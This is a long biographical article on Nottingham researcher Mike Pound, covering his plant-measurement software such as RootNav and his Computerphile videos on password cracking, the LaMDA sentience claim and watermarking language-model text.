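# Mike Pound: Nottingham computer vision researcher and Computerphile presenter

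## Education, posts and teaching at Nottingham, and the Computerphile channel

Michael "Mike" Pound is an associate professor of computer science at the University of Nottingham in England. He builds software that measures things in images, most often plants, and teaches computer security to undergraduates. Most people who recognise him probably know him from Computerphile, a YouTube channel on computer science with about two and a half million subscribers, where he has explained password cracking, language models and many other topics. In a May 2024 video on the channel, he asked whether generative AI had peaked.

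### Computer vision and neural networks

Pound's field is computer vision, which gets computers to extract information from images and video. A digital photograph reaches the computer as a grid of numbers, typically three for each dot of colour, so a picture a thousand dots wide and a thousand high is three million numbers. The task is difficult because none of those numbers marks where a leaf stops and the wall behind it starts. A vision program has to use them to work out something a biologist can use, such as the number of leaves or the length of a root.

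Pound told Earl (2019) in *Meet the Beacon*, an interview for a university blog, that computer vision still lagged some way behind human sight. People can compare and measure even objects as complicated as plants very quickly, usually from a single angle. But nobody can measure thousands of plants every day, which is why his work is useful in practice.

Biologists call this kind of measurement plant phenotyping, the recording of a plant's observable traits, such as root length or number of ears. A 2021 paper by Pound and three colleagues, listed in the University of Nottingham's *Dr MICHAEL POUND's Outputs (46)*, uses a wider definition that includes biochemistry and physiology. Breeders want to know which varieties cope with drought or poor soil, and geneticists want to know which genes are responsible. Both need measurements from many plants to answer these questions.

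Much of Pound's software uses neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights. A training procedure adjusts these weights using examples, so nobody has to write a rule for what a leaf looks like. The network multiplies the numbers that make up a picture by its weights, adds the results, and repeats the process in further rounds to produce an answer, such as which pixels are leaf and which are background. During training, software compares that answer with one a person has marked by hand. It works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, then shifts the weight a little in that direction. After enough examples, the network may also work on new pictures, especially if they resemble the ones used in training.

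Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. In a network for images, the early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and the later ones to larger shapes. In *Swift* (2022), Earl asked Pound to describe his research in ten words or fewer, and Pound answered, "I use machine learning to quickly analyse biological images."

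Two more terms, "generative AI" and "large language model", come up mostly in his videos. Generative AI means models that produce text, images or other content, whereas a plant-measuring network produces only a label or a measurement. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, then usually trained further to answer and act on requests. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next, and training raises the probability of the one that actually follows. To write, the software picks a likely continuation, adds it to the passage and runs the model again.

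Pound has also published research using generative models that make pictures. The University of Nottingham lists a 2024 conference paper by Pound, Zane Hartley and two others on using the image generator Stable Diffusion to restyle synthetic pictures of plants to look real. They worked with synthetic pictures because these can spare researchers much of the cost of creating training data. A 2022 paper he wrote with Matthew Yates and others evaluated artificial aerial photographs.

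### From tracking people to measuring plants

Pound took both his degrees at Nottingham. According to a copy of his record on ORCID, a registry where researchers list their own degrees and posts, he studied there for a BSc from 2003 to 2006 and a PhD in computer science from 2006 to 2010. The computer science bibliography dblp also dates his thesis, *Tracking and identifying groups of moving targets using probabilistic parsing*, to 2010. The university's online list of computer science theses, *Browse by Faculties and Schools*, had no entry for him in January 2026.

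In the title, "tracking" means following a moving thing through a video, which requires working out which shape in each new frame is the same person as before. Groups make this harder because people walk in front of one another, join up and drift apart. "Parsing" comes from the study of language. A parser uses the rules of a grammar to work out how a string of words forms phrases and how those phrases form a sentence. A probabilistic parser attaches a probability to each rule, so that it can choose the likeliest structure when several fit the same string. The title suggests that the paths of single people take the place of words and the groups take the place of phrases.

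On his University of Nottingham staff page, *Michael Pound*, he describes his work in this period as tracking humans and objects and detecting groups and events in video. Others at Nottingham had worked on tracking before him. In his doctoral thesis, *Visual Tracking*, Andrew French (2005) developed a system that used image analysis to guide a robot as it placed a sensor on the back of a feeding pig, then turned to methods for tracking whole groups of animals. French is now a professor, leads the computer vision laboratory where Pound works, and has written many papers with him.

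Pound's first paper in dblp dates from 2008, when he was still a doctoral student. It describes a way to sense several touches at once, and how hard each finger is pressing, on arbitrary surfaces. One of his co-authors was Tony Pridmore, who was also a recurring co-author on the plant papers for more than a decade afterwards.

Pound turned to plant research after his doctorate. The copy of his ORCID record lists a research fellowship in biosciences from 2011, and by 2014 he was publishing on how to rebuild the surface of a plant shoot from several photographs. In 2019, he told Earl that perhaps his favourite moment so far had been releasing his tools for measuring roots, which biologists then downloaded thousands of times.

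### Research fellow, assistant professor, associate professor

The records conflict on what came next. The ORCID copy lists Pound as an assistant professor from 2016, but in March 2019 Earl introduced him as a Nottingham Research Fellow in the Future Food Beacon, a university programme that brings together food and crop researchers from different departments. Pound spoke of the fellowship in the future tense, saying that he would be working on numerous projects and that the programme's mentoring would help him establish himself as an independent researcher. These remarks are odd if he had already been an assistant professor for three years.

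The university's later accounts support this. In May 2022 Earl wrote that Pound had been a research fellow, then an assistant professor, and had recently become an associate professor. His profile on the programme's site, the University of Nottingham's *Dr Michael Pound*, also says he started there as a research fellow. So the assistant professorship most likely began after March 2019, and the 2016 date is either a mistake or refers to some other change of post. His staff page and the University of Nottingham's *Computer Vision Laboratory* page still list him as an associate professor.

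According to the laboratory's page, he works on medical imaging and problems from engineering and physics as well as plants, and he chairs an international workshop on computer vision for plant phenotyping. Some of his papers in the University of Nottingham's repository are unrelated to plants. With Yong En Kok and others, he trained a network to tell arthritic from healthy cartilage by the way it scatters laser light. With Alexander Bowler and Nicholas Watson, he used ultrasound and machine learning to monitor beer fermentation without taking samples.

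Pound told Earl that working between two fields can be awkward. He doesn't usually work on very specific problems in computer science or study plant biology directly, so he has to find projects that are useful to both fields. A standard algorithm would often do the job, but a computer scientist also wants to improve on it. Much of the time, he said, his research centres on a problem he does not personally understand, so he relies on his collaborators' knowledge. This may account for some of his skill as an explainer, since he probably spends much of his working week making himself clear to people from other disciplines.

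Pound, who later gained a reputation as a sceptic, also told Earl in that interview that the progress of deep learning had been "a constant surprise for years". Each time he thought performance had reached a plateau, he said, a new algorithm or technique moved everything forward. The interview was in May 2022, two years before the video on whether generative AI had peaked.

### Teaching

Pound is in charge of the third-year Computer Security module. Before that, according to his University of Nottingham staff page, he taught two database modules, G51DBS and G64DBS.

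None of this overlaps much with his research. The University of Nottingham lists no papers by him on passwords or encryption from 2020 onwards. He speaks about security as a lecturer who teaches it, though viewers of those videos may take him for a security researcher. His published research is in image analysis. Language models are closer to his research because they are neural networks, which he also trains, but his are mostly built for images and sensor readings.

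### Computerphile

Computerphile publishes videos about computing, from encryption to old arcade machines. TheTVDB's episode guide, *Computerphile*, dates the channel's opening announcement to 15 April 2013. In that video, the makers asked viewers what they would like to see. The first regular episode, on 17 May, featured a member of Nottingham Hackspace who had built his own cabinet to play *Defender*. An episode about web cookies and the new European laws on them followed four days later.

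Sean Riley films and edits the videos. Episode descriptions from the channel's first weeks, which TheTVDB reproduces, credit him, as does the description of Computerphile's *Mike Pound Q&A* (2020). The mathematics channel Numberphile lists him as "Sean Riley from Computerphile" among the contributors to its *pi million*.

Computerphile is also linked to Brady Haran, the creator of Numberphile. Haran worked as a journalist in Australia and then as a video journalist for the BBC before making his own programmes online, according to the Simons Foundation's *Brady Haran*. His other channels include Periodic Videos, on chemistry, and Sixty Symbols, on physics. Both feature Nottingham scientists, so a computing channel with Nottingham computer scientists was a natural addition. Computerphile describes itself as a sister project to Numberphile, and the credits suggest that Riley, not Haran, does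 the filming.

It is less clear how closely the channel is tied to the university. On his staff page, Pound calls it "the University's popular YouTube channel". *The Anonymisation Problem*, from Nottingham's digital research institute Horizon, describes it as a way for academics, researchers and doctoral students to present their work to a wider public. The early videos fit that description. One of the first, about making music with floppy disk drives, featured Alex Pinkney of the computer science department, who completed a thesis there in 2015, according to the university. Video descriptions also link to the department.

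It seems fairer to call Computerphile an independent production that relies heavily on the University for its experts than to call it "the University's" channel. It has an outside sponsor, the trading firm Jane Street, and many of its guests come from elsewhere. In 2016 it ran videos with Steve Simske of HP Labs, although he was also an honorary professor at Nottingham. According to Episode Calendar, in 2025 it went to a conference held by the chip maker Nvidia and interviewed the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

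The best figures for Computerphile's audience come from vidIQ, an analytics company. Its *Computerphile YouTube Channel Stats*, updated on 16 May 2025, listed 2.53 million subscribers, 850 videos and 224 million views. That is an average of about 264,000 views per video, though on YouTube hits get far more views than other videos. New videos came out about once a week and averaged nearly 17 minutes. The channel had gained roughly 10,000 subscribers in the previous 30 days, an increase of 0.4%. If that pace has held, it should have around 2.7 million subscribers at the end of 2026.

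The channel is still active. The streaming service Plex lists 14 *Computerphile* episodes for 2026. Before each recording, the crew asks the guest a trivial question to test the microphone, and the first 2026 episode collects the answers to the 2025 question, tea or coffee.

Pound was appearing on Computerphile by 2016. Episode Calendar lists him as "Image Analyst Dr Mike Pound" in an episode that year on space carving, a method from his own field that recovers a solid shape by starting with a full block and removing whatever the photographs rule out. He was still a regular in 2025, when he explained a security weakness of generative AI.

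By August 2020 he was familiar enough for Computerphile to give him a video of his own, in which he answered viewers' questions. According to a timestamped list that one viewer posted under the video, they asked why anyone would do a PhD, how researchers design deep learning networks, whether encrypted messaging has government back doors, and what was the worst code he had ever written. Another viewer joked that he was single-handedly responsible for 80% of the channel's subscribers. A third wrote that one of his videos had helped them understand a difficult concept before a master's exam, and that beer had been sent to Nottingham in thanks. People who comment on a video about Pound are mostly people who like him, so the comments don't measure how well he teaches, but they do show that some viewers were using the videos to study.

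## Measuring plants from photographs

Pound's research reaches far fewer people than his videos do. Its users are mostly biologists with more plants than they can measure. They need so many because most traits that matter to a farmer, such as root depth, depend on many genes, each with a small effect. To find those genes, geneticists cross two varieties and grow the descendants. They then check whether plants that inherited a particular stretch of DNA from one parent have deeper roots, on average, than plants that inherited it from the other. They call a stretch associated with such a difference a quantitative trait locus, or QTL. Even plants with identical genes grow differently, so a small effect only becomes clear when geneticists compare hundreds of plants.

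Geneticists can read plants' DNA much faster than anyone can measure the plants. Ubbens and Stavness (2017), in *Deep Plant Phenomics*, blamed this bottleneck for slow progress on breeding problems such as drought resistance.

Plant breeders have mostly worked without measuring roots. Wheat supplies about a fifth of the world's calories, yet Atkinson, Wingen and colleagues noted in *Phenotyping pipeline reveals major seedling root growth QTL in hexaploid wheat* (2015) that breeding programmes had not directly considered the layout of its roots, mainly because soil hides them. Some high-yielding Green Revolution wheats have less than two-thirds of the average root mass of certain traditional varieties.

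### Why roots are hard for software

Growing seedlings on wet paper gets rid of the soil, but the photographs are still difficult to analyse. A root may be only a few pixels wide but belong to a network that spreads across millions of pixels. Shrinking the picture blurs away the fine roots, while cutting it into tiles removes the context needed to tell a main root from a side root, since the two often look identical close up. Roots also cross and grow side by side, and where they touch, a program that has found the root pixels must still work out which root each pixel belongs to.

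Older automatic programs separated root from background, cleaned up the result and measured what was left. *RootNav 2.0* (Yasrab, Atkinson and colleagues, 2019), which Pound co-wrote, explains that a mistake in the first step carries through to the measurements, so most of these programs kept to crude traits such as the width of the whole root system. The alternative was for an expert to trace every root by hand, which was so slow that many experiments measured little more than the main root.

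### RootNav

Pound's first widely used tool, *RootNav* (Pound, French and colleagues, 2013), was a compromise between the two, in which the software did the tracing while a person supervised. French and Tony Pridmore were the other computer scientists on the paper, and Jonathan Atkinson, Darren Wells and Malcolm Bennett came from plant science.

RootNav first estimates how likely each pixel is to be root, using expectation maximisation, an algorithm that sorts data into groups without labelled examples. The algorithm starts with a rough description of the pixels in each group and calculates the probability that each pixel belongs to each group. It then uses those probabilities to improve the descriptions, and repeats the two steps until the probabilities barely change. The result is called a probability map on the University of Nottingham's page for the software.

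Next, the user marks the seed and the root tips, and RootNav searches for the best path between them, favouring pixels that are probably root over background. The 2013 paper compares this to route planning in a car's satnav, which is presumably where the name comes from. The user then checks the proposed paths and corrects any mistakes, such as those caused by tangled roots or noise in the photograph.

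The software stores each root as a line and records its place in the root system. A separate viewer uses those lines to count the roots and to calculate their lengths and angles, along with the width and depth of the system. It also calculates the area of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make stretched around all the roots.

To test RootNav, the 2013 paper compared its results on winter wheat with manual analysis. It also demonstrated the tool on rice, rapeseed and *Arabidopsis*, a small weed that plant biologists use as a standard laboratory species. Four example traits differed clearly between some of the wheat varieties.

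The 2015 wheat study is better evidence that the measurements were useful, because it led to a genetic finding that biologists could follow up. Atkinson and colleagues crossed two British winter wheats, Savannah and Rialto, and used RootNav on photographs of 1,709 seedlings. They measured 25 traits and found 29 QTLs, which are regions of the genome associated with variation in a trait. Eleven lay on one chromosome, 6D, which suggests a single gene there has a large effect on root growth. Two other root QTLs coincided with QTLs for grain yield and nitrogen uptake, which the team had measured in field trials in England and France. Pound was a co-author, so this was not independent use of his software.

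It also took the most experienced users about two minutes per image, or roughly 57 hours for 1,709 images.

### Shoots in three dimensions

The shoot, the part of a plant above ground, is easier to photograph, but its leaves hide one another, and a long leaf pointing at the camera looks short. Pound's 2014 work on shoots dealt with these problems by combining several photographs into a 3D model.

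Researchers usually measure plants from photographs by finding the same point in two photographs taken from known positions and calculating where it is in space. This method works poorly for cereals. According to *High-throughput 3D modelling to dissect the genetic control of leaf elongation*, a study of barley, their leaves are so thin, plain and uniform in colour that standard matching cannot reconstruct them accurately. Researchers often work from the plant's outline instead, using a method called space carving, which Pound explained on Computerphile in 2016. With too few photographs, however, the resulting model includes parts that the real plant doesn't have.

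Pound's group therefore took a lot of photographs. For one set of wheat plants, they dug up each plant, carried it to a studio near the field and stood it on a turntable in front of three fixed cameras, which took at least 40 pictures. A target of known size in the scene helped with the 3D reconstruction. The pictures later proved useful for training neural networks as well.

### Two papers from 2017

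In *Deep machine learning provides state-of-the-art performance in image-based plant phenotyping*, Pound, Atkinson and colleagues (2017) used a neural network to detect whether a square of 32 by 32 pixels contained a root tip, a much narrower task than tracing a root system. A second network classified larger squares from images of wheat shoots as leaf tips, leaf bases, ear tips, ear bases or none of these. Pound developed the deep learning system and worked on the method with French, Wells and Pridmore. Atkinson and others collected and labelled the data.

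RootNav users had already marked the root tips in photographs of 2,697 seedlings, which gave the team much of the labelling it needed for the roots. The team's software cut out a square around each tip, then twice as many squares that contained no tip. Half of those came from further along the roots, to stop the network from mistaking other parts of a root for tips. The team kept back a fifth of the resulting 43,641 squares for checking. The shoot network had 62,118 squares, cut from 1,664 hand-labelled photographs.

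The root network classified 98.4% of the held-back squares correctly and the shoot network 97.3%, compared with the 80–90% typical of earlier systems. Leaf tips were the hardest to classify, at 95.2%. These figures may be slightly inflated because the team split the squares at random, so squares from the same photograph could end up in both the training set and the held-back set.

To find root tips in a whole photograph, the software moved the square across it four pixels at a time and ran the network at each position. It labelled 99.85% of pixels correctly on 20 root photographs that the network had not been trained on, but a blank map would also have scored well because nearly all of those pixels are far from a root tip.

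The genetic test is more informative. Pound and colleagues went back to the 1,709 seedlings and calculated simple traits from the positions of the root tips alone. For example, they estimated total root length by adding up the straight-line distances from each tip to an estimated seed position. Many of the original 29 QTLs depended on root angles, which the team couldn't calculate from the tips, so they compared the remaining 14. The automatic method found 12 of these and no additional QTLs.

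There are two reasons to be cautious about this number. The same 1,709 photographs were part of the network's training set, so the test could not show how well the method would work on a new population. The 14 QTLs also overlap. Seven are for different traits but lie in roughly the same place on chromosome 6D, as one would expect if a gene there makes the root system bigger. The hand measurements had identified four regions of the genome, and the automatic method found three of them. The missing region affected only the horizontal centre of the root system, which the paper describes as of little biological interest.

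Pound, Atkinson, Wells, Pridmore and French also wrote the year's other paper, *Deep Learning for Multi-Task Plant Phenotyping*, which is about counting wheat ears, or spikes, and the smaller spikelets that make them up. Spikelets hold the grain, so both counts matter for yield. The team released a set of wheat photographs called ACID, with the position of every spike and spikelet marked. It contains 520 images, according to Plantae's *Deep learning for multi-task plant phenotyping*.

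This network worked on larger pieces of the image. It produced a heat map, a second picture that is bright wherever the network has probably found a spike or spikelet, so counting the bright spots gives the number of each. It could also classify the whole image, which is why it was called "multi-task". It counted spikes with 95.91% accuracy and spikelets with 99.66% accuracy.

### What RootNav 2.0 automated

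In the first version of RootNav, a person marked the seed and root tips and checked the routes. The 2019 version, described in a paper with Robail Yasrab as first author and Pound as last, marks the seed and tips automatically and omits the check.

Its network turns each photograph into five maps. One shows the main roots, another shows the side roots, and the other three show the likely positions of seeds, main root tips and side root tips. Training is awkward because nearly every pixel in a root photograph is background, so a network that found no roots would still label most pixels correctly. Yasrab and colleagues therefore gave more weight to mistakes on rare kinds of pixel. The weight for each kind was the median frequency of all the kinds divided by its own frequency.

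The software then traces the roots much as the first version did. For main roots it uses a search called A*, which always continues from the pixel *p* with the lowest value of

*f(p) = g(p) + h(p)*

Here *g* is the cost of the path so far and *h* is the distance still to go. A pixel in the middle of a root adds 0.01 to *g*, one near the edge adds up to 0.1, and one that is not the right kind of root adds 10. About 1,000 pixels along the middle of a root therefore add as much as a single pixel of background, so the path normally leaves the root only to cross a gap in the map. Once the software has joined every main root to a seed, it joins each side root to a main root.

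Yasrab and colleagues tested this on 50 wheat photographs that they had kept out of training. They compared its measurements with careful ones an expert had made using the first RootNav, and reported the agreement as *r*², which is 1 when a straight line relates the two sets of measurements perfectly. *r*² was above 0.99 for maximum depth, maximum width and convex hull area, but only 0.64 for the number of main roots and 0.72 for the number of side roots.

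Depth is easier to get right than a root count because it depends only on the seed and the lowest tip. The software can miss several side roots and still measure depth correctly, but missing even one root makes the count wrong. Most of the errors in counting main roots were off by one, often near the seed, where main and side roots look alike. In the first RootNav, a person would have fixed these. The paper's abstract describes the accuracy as comparable to the original tool's, but this is true only of some traits, as the discussion section acknowledges.

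The network could also learn new species from fewer photographs if training started from the wheat network's weights, whereas training from scratch on such small sets failed. With 200 training images of *Arabidopsis* it worked fairly well, although it found the right number of plants in only 60% of the test images. The miscounts were usually due to it detecting plants that were not there. With 91 training images of rapeseed, *r*² ranged from 0.54 to 0.94 on a test set of 15 photographs.

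The average time per image fell in all three species:

| Plant | RootNav with an expert user | RootNav 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 68.8 seconds | 8.2 seconds |
| *Arabidopsis* | 109.8 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Rapeseed | 132.4 seconds | 14.0 seconds |

The times understate the difference, because the first column is a person's working time and the second is a computer's, which can run overnight.

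### Where the work stands now

In 2017 Pound and his co-authors predicted a paradigm shift towards deep learning in plant measurement. A 2024 review, *The State of the Art in Root System Architecture Image Analysis*, judged that this was coming true. Pound was less optimistic in *Deep learning in plant phenotyping*, a 2025 letter he wrote with Ubbens, Stavness and others. They reviewed the field's first ten years and found that most specialist networks still do badly on other people's photographs.

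Researchers call the cause domain shift. A network trained on one laboratory's pictures is fitted to that laboratory's camera, lighting, background and plant varieties, and a change in any of these can make it less accurate. Retraining would help, but most biologists don't know how to do it, and labelling enough new pictures can take as much time as the automation saves. Some methods try to adapt a network without new labels. In one leaf-counting experiment that the letter cites, this raised *r*² from 0.09 to 0.34. That is a large improvement, but 0.34 is probably still too low to be of practical use.

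RootNav 2.0 has the same problem. Ubbens and colleagues describe it as simple to retrain from the command line, but users need some expertise to install it and perhaps 100 labelled images of their own. Researchers have still used it, and the letter mentions a 2022 study in which it took about five seconds per image, fast enough to screen hundreds of wheat lines.

General-purpose vision models, which are very large networks trained on huge collections of everyday pictures, might eventually remove the need for retraining. The letter reports that these models have learned something about plants but often did worse than purpose-built tools, even after further training on plant images. It rates models that take a visual prompt as more promising. The user marks one wheat head in a photograph, and the model looks for the others. In the letter's examples, one such model, T-Rex2, found densely packed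 heads with few false alarms, though it missed some. This assessment dates from August 2025, and general models have probably improved since.

In 2024 Pound, Wells, Atkinson and others published 3D reconstructions of wheat made with two newer techniques, neural radiance fields and Gaussian splatting. The first trains a network to represent the light around a plant, and the second builds the scene from many small, soft-edged blobs. Both can produce a detailed model without hand-written rules for matching points on the leaves, but they need many photographs and a plant that stays still, which is difficult in a windy field. Rebuilding a plant from one photograph is even harder, and *Evaluation of one-image 3D reconstruction for plant model generation*, from January 2026, still describes it as particularly challenging.

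The letter also openly criticizes how computer scientists, Pound included, have spent their time. It advises against designing a new network for each set of plant pictures unless there is a demonstrated need, and recommends adapting existing tools, many of them open source. It uses RootNav 2.0 as an example, noting that many of the papers that cite it propose another deep learning method for the same problem. RootNav 2.0 also had a custom network, because the standard ones needed too much memory to process a root photograph at the resolution that fine roots require.

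Pound had described to Earl the same temptation to improve an algorithm that was already good enough, and the letter supports the biologists' view.

Pound's group has generally published its tools, which allows others to adapt them. The first RootNav has been on the software site SourceForge since 2012. In *AutoRoot*, Pound, Fozard and colleagues (2017) released a fully automatic root-measuring program as open source. For the root-tip paper, the team published the photographs, the trained networks and the scripts. RootNav 2.0 came with its code under the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone use and modify it, and with its trained networks, so a laboratory with different plants doesn't have to start from scratch.

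## Explaining passwords and language models on Computerphile

Pound started on Computerphile with the subject he researches. His first credited video, *Digital Images*, came out on 15 February 2015 and explained how a computer represents a picture. He features in about 125 of the roughly 885 entries that TheTVDB lists up to mid-June 2026, or about one in seven. The count is approximate because some entries have no description.

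All 14 of his 2015 videos were about images. In February, when people online disagreed about the colours of a dress in a photograph, Computerphile asked him about it. He also explained how a camera's sensor records colour, why JPEG compression distorts text and, in October, how photo filters blur a picture.

He turned to security in March 2016 with a video on the buffer overflow, an attack that sends a program more data than it has room for, so the excess overwrites other parts of its memory. Later that year he told Keeper Security, which sells a password manager, that the university had asked him to teach its core security module, so he first had to explore the subject thoroughly. In 2017, 13 of his 17 videos were about security or encryption. One of the other four was about A*, the search method that RootNav 2.0 later used to trace roots.

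The episode descriptions describe him as a research fellow in February 2015, a lecturer in February 2016 and an assistant professor a week later. This makes the 2016 date for his assistant professorship in his ORCID record more credible than it seemed from the university's later accounts. He may have held a teaching post before he took up the Future Food fellowship.

Pound's first video on neural networks came out in May 2016, and he returned to the subject often. Another presenter, Rob Miles, did most of the early videos on language models, covering OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Pound began covering language models too in 2022, while continuing to make videos about security.

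### Password Cracking

*Password Cracking*, from 13 July 2016, is the best documented of Pound's explanations because Vidivic's 2017 blog post, *How Secure is Your Password and How to Protect it*, transcribes nearly all of it.

A well-run website stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is a string of gibberish that a mathematical function calculates from the password. The same password always gives the same hash, but there is no practical way to work backwards from the hash to the password. When someone logs in, the site hashes what they typed and checks whether the result matches the stored hash.

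Thieves who steal the hashes can't reverse them either, but they can guess passwords. They hash a guess such as "password1" and look for the result in the stolen list. If it is there, somebody's password is "password1". They can check each guess against the whole list at once, unless the site added different random text to each password before hashing it, a precaution called salting.

Guessing therefore depends on speed. Pound borrowed Beast, a server his department used for deep learning, which had four Titan X graphics cards. A graphics card has thousands of small processors that perform the same operation on different data at the same time. It was designed to draw 3D scenes, but the department had bought these cards because training a neural network also involves a huge number of similar calculations. The cards suit password guessing too, because no guess depends on the result of another.

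Pound ran the cracking program hashcat against hashes made with MD5, an old function that some sites still used. Each of the four cards could test about 10 billion guesses a second, and the program reported 38 billion in total during one run. Keeper Security and Null Byte's *'Beast' Cracks Billions of Passwords in Seconds* (2016) both give 10 billion for the whole machine, presumably because the figure for one card was mistaken for the total.

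The simplest attack, brute force, tries every combination. If each character can take *c* values and the password has *n* characters, there are *cⁿ* possibilities. At 40 billion guesses a second, trying them all takes:

| Password | Possibilities | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 lower-case letters, then 2 digits | 26⁶ × 10² ≈ 31 billion | under 1 second |
| 8 lower-case letters | 26⁸ ≈ 209 billion | 5 seconds |
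| 8 letters, digits or symbols | 90⁸ ≈ 4.3 million billion | 30 hours |
| 9 letters, digits or symbols | 90⁹ ≈ 390 million billion | 16 weeks |
| 10 letters or digits | 62¹⁰ ≈ 840 million billion | 8 months |

Pound said in the video that brute force became "pretty difficult" at eight characters with symbols. That is true for an on-camera demonstration, but a thief with a valuable list could easily wait 30 hours.

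Attackers mostly use a quicker method, the dictionary attack, which starts with words and passwords that people are likely to choose. Pound tried one on a practice file of about 6,500 hashes that comes with hashcat. With a short dictionary, he found only one match. He then added rules that altered each entry in common ways, such as changing the case or replacing "I" with "1", and found about a thousand with the same dictionary. Including his earlier brute-force results, he had about 1,700 passwords, or 26% of the file.

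Next he switched to the RockYou list, about 14 million real passwords leaked from a company's database. Altering the entries slowed Beast to between 8 and 10 billion guesses a second, but the total recovered reached 3,000 after about ten seconds. When the run was 47% complete, the total was close to 3,500, roughly half the file. Pound said he had previously recovered 60 or 70% fairly easily.

These percentages don't show how many real passwords the same attack would crack, because the file was practice material, with hashes chosen to range from very easy to nearly impossible. The individual passwords are more informative. "laurence0901" has 12 characters and would take years to find by brute force, but it is a name followed by four digits. The longer "spacelightning" is just two common words.

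### What he told users to do

Pound told Keeper Security that people keep making the same mistakes, such as adding a couple of digits to the end of a word or replacing "a" with "@". Cracking rules already include both. Swear words don't help either, since they are in the dictionaries that password crackers use. He recommended a different long, random password for each site, because thieves who crack a password on one site try it on others.

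He thought nine random characters, including symbols, was "probably a safe position to start", though he conceded that nine might be crackable within five years. This was optimistic even in 2016 for a site still using MD5, since the table gives a cracking time of 16 weeks. His own passwords were mostly 12 or 16 characters long, and 12 characters would have taken Beast more than 200,000 years to crack.

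Nobody can remember dozens of passwords like that, so Pound recommended a password manager, which generates and stores them. Keeper Security had an obvious interest in publishing this advice, but he also gave it in a 2019 Computerphile video on how password managers work.

In 2018 he made a video on diceware, a method for creating the few passwords a person has to remember. The user rolls five dice to pick each word from a list of 7,776. Two words give only about 60 million possibilities, which Beast could have tried in a few thousandths of a second. Five give 7,776⁵, or about 28 billion billion, which would have taken it more than 20 years. The method works because the dice choose the words, whereas people tend to pick words that go together.

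Users can't control how a site stores their passwords. In the video, Pound urged developers to replace MD5 with something like SHA-512. His advice to Keeper Security was better because it focused on slowing each guess. Functions such as bcrypt and PBKDF2 do this by repeating their calculations many times. A legitimate user doesn't notice the delay at login, but it slows every guess an attacker makes. If Beast could test only 10,000 guesses a second, the five-second search for eight lower-case letters would take eight months.

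He also advised companies to stop forcing staff to change their passwords frequently. By December 2025 he was explaining passkeys, which replace the password with a secret key that stays on the user's device. The website stores only a matching public key, so an attacker who breaches the site finds no passwords to guess.

### Was LaMDA sentient?

In June 2022 Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, or able to feel. The Conversation reported that Google denied this and put him on leave. According to The NESS's *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022), he was put on leave for breaking a confidentiality agreement by releasing a transcript.

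LaMDA's replies in the transcript included claims that it was a person and felt pleasure and joy. Lemoine (2022) explained in *Is LaMDA Sentient?* that he and a collaborator had combined several sessions and edited some of their own prompts, but not LaMDA's replies.

Pound gave his answer in the title of a Computerphile video on 17 June, *No, it's not Sentient*. The best clue to his reasoning comes from an interview with the YouTuber David Bombal six weeks later, whose chapter list in Metacast's *Learn AI for Free!* (2022) includes "Can Python functions get lonely?" In Python, a programming language, a function is a piece of code that takes an input, returns a result and stops. A language model runs in much the same way. It calculates a reply when someone sends it text and calculates nothing between messages, so nothing is happening then that could amount to missing company. That seems to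 be the point of Pound's question.

Another reason for doubt is that LaMDA had learned to continue text written by people, who often write about their feelings. Lemoine also asked leading questions. He told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, then asked whether this was true. A model trained on human conversation would probably agree whether or not it felt anything.

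However, the comparison with a Python function rules out only loneliness between messages, not some kind of feeling while the model is running. People have gaps in consciousness too, for instance under a general anaesthetic. Functionalists, philosophers who think that having a mind depends on how a system's parts work together and not on what they are made of, could also object to the word "function", because people get lonely even though no single one of the signal-passing cells in their brains does.

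This is a strong objection to the view that a program could never be sentient. It doesn't help Lemoine much, because his evidence was what the chatbot had written, and its training explains that well enough. Computerphile covered the philosophical side a month later with Mark Jago, a philosophy professor at Nottingham.

### Watermarking a model's text

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and teachers soon wanted to know which essays it had written. In the February 2023 video *Ch(e)at GPT?*, Pound explained a method for hiding a statistical signal in a model's text. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland had proposed it the month before in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*.

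The method also uses a hash. Before the model picks each word, the software hashes the previous one and uses the result to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then raises the scores of the green words slightly. When several words would fit, the model picks a green one more often than it otherwise would. When only one word makes sense, the boost is too small to change the choice, so "Ireland" can still follow "Northern" even if "Ireland" is red. The lists change after every word, so readers don't see the same words favoured throughout the text.

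Anyone who knows how the software makes the lists can recreate them and count the green words, without access to the model. If the text has *T* words, *G* of them green, and green words make up a fraction *γ* of the vocabulary, the test statistic is

*z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))*

The top line is the number of green words above what chance would give. The bottom line is the standard deviation, the typical size of a difference due to chance. If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-word text would contain about 100 green words by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. For a text with 140 green words, *z* is 40 divided by 7.1, or about 5.7. Fewer than one in ten million unmarked texts would score that high.

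Short texts are much harder to judge. In a 20-word text, the same proportion of green words, 14, gives a *z* of only 1.8, which is common by chance. Rewriting also weakens the signal. If a student rewrote half of the 200-word text, the count might fall to about 120 and *z* to 2.8. Roughly one in 400 honest essays would score as high, so a university that checked thousands of them at that threshold would accuse several innocent students. The method also works only if the company that runs the model agrees to use it.

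Raschka, in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, reports that Anthropic has announced a watermark for the text its Claude models write. Computerphile returned to the subject in 2026. Summify's *How Watermarks Track AI Generated Content*, a machine-written summary of that video, describes a newer method in which candidate words compete in a small tournament, with scores determined by a secret key and the previous four words or word-pieces. The signal is still unreliable in passages of fewer than about 200 word-pieces, and it is weak in computer code, where the model has less choice about what comes next.

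### Advice for learners and professionals

The Bombal interview was aimed at people who wanted to work in AI, and much of it was practical. It covered the main kinds of machine learning, then what to study and which tools to use. The tools included PyTorch, a free Python library for building neural networks, and Google Colab, which runs users' code on Google's computers so that beginners don't need a machine like Beast. The episode notes also link to Andrew Ng's introductory course *AI For Everyone*, the much harder textbook *Deep Learning*, and Pound's own Computerphile playlists. One of these is a ten-part course on data analysis from 2019, which has several episodes on plotting, cleaning and reducing data before it covers prediction.

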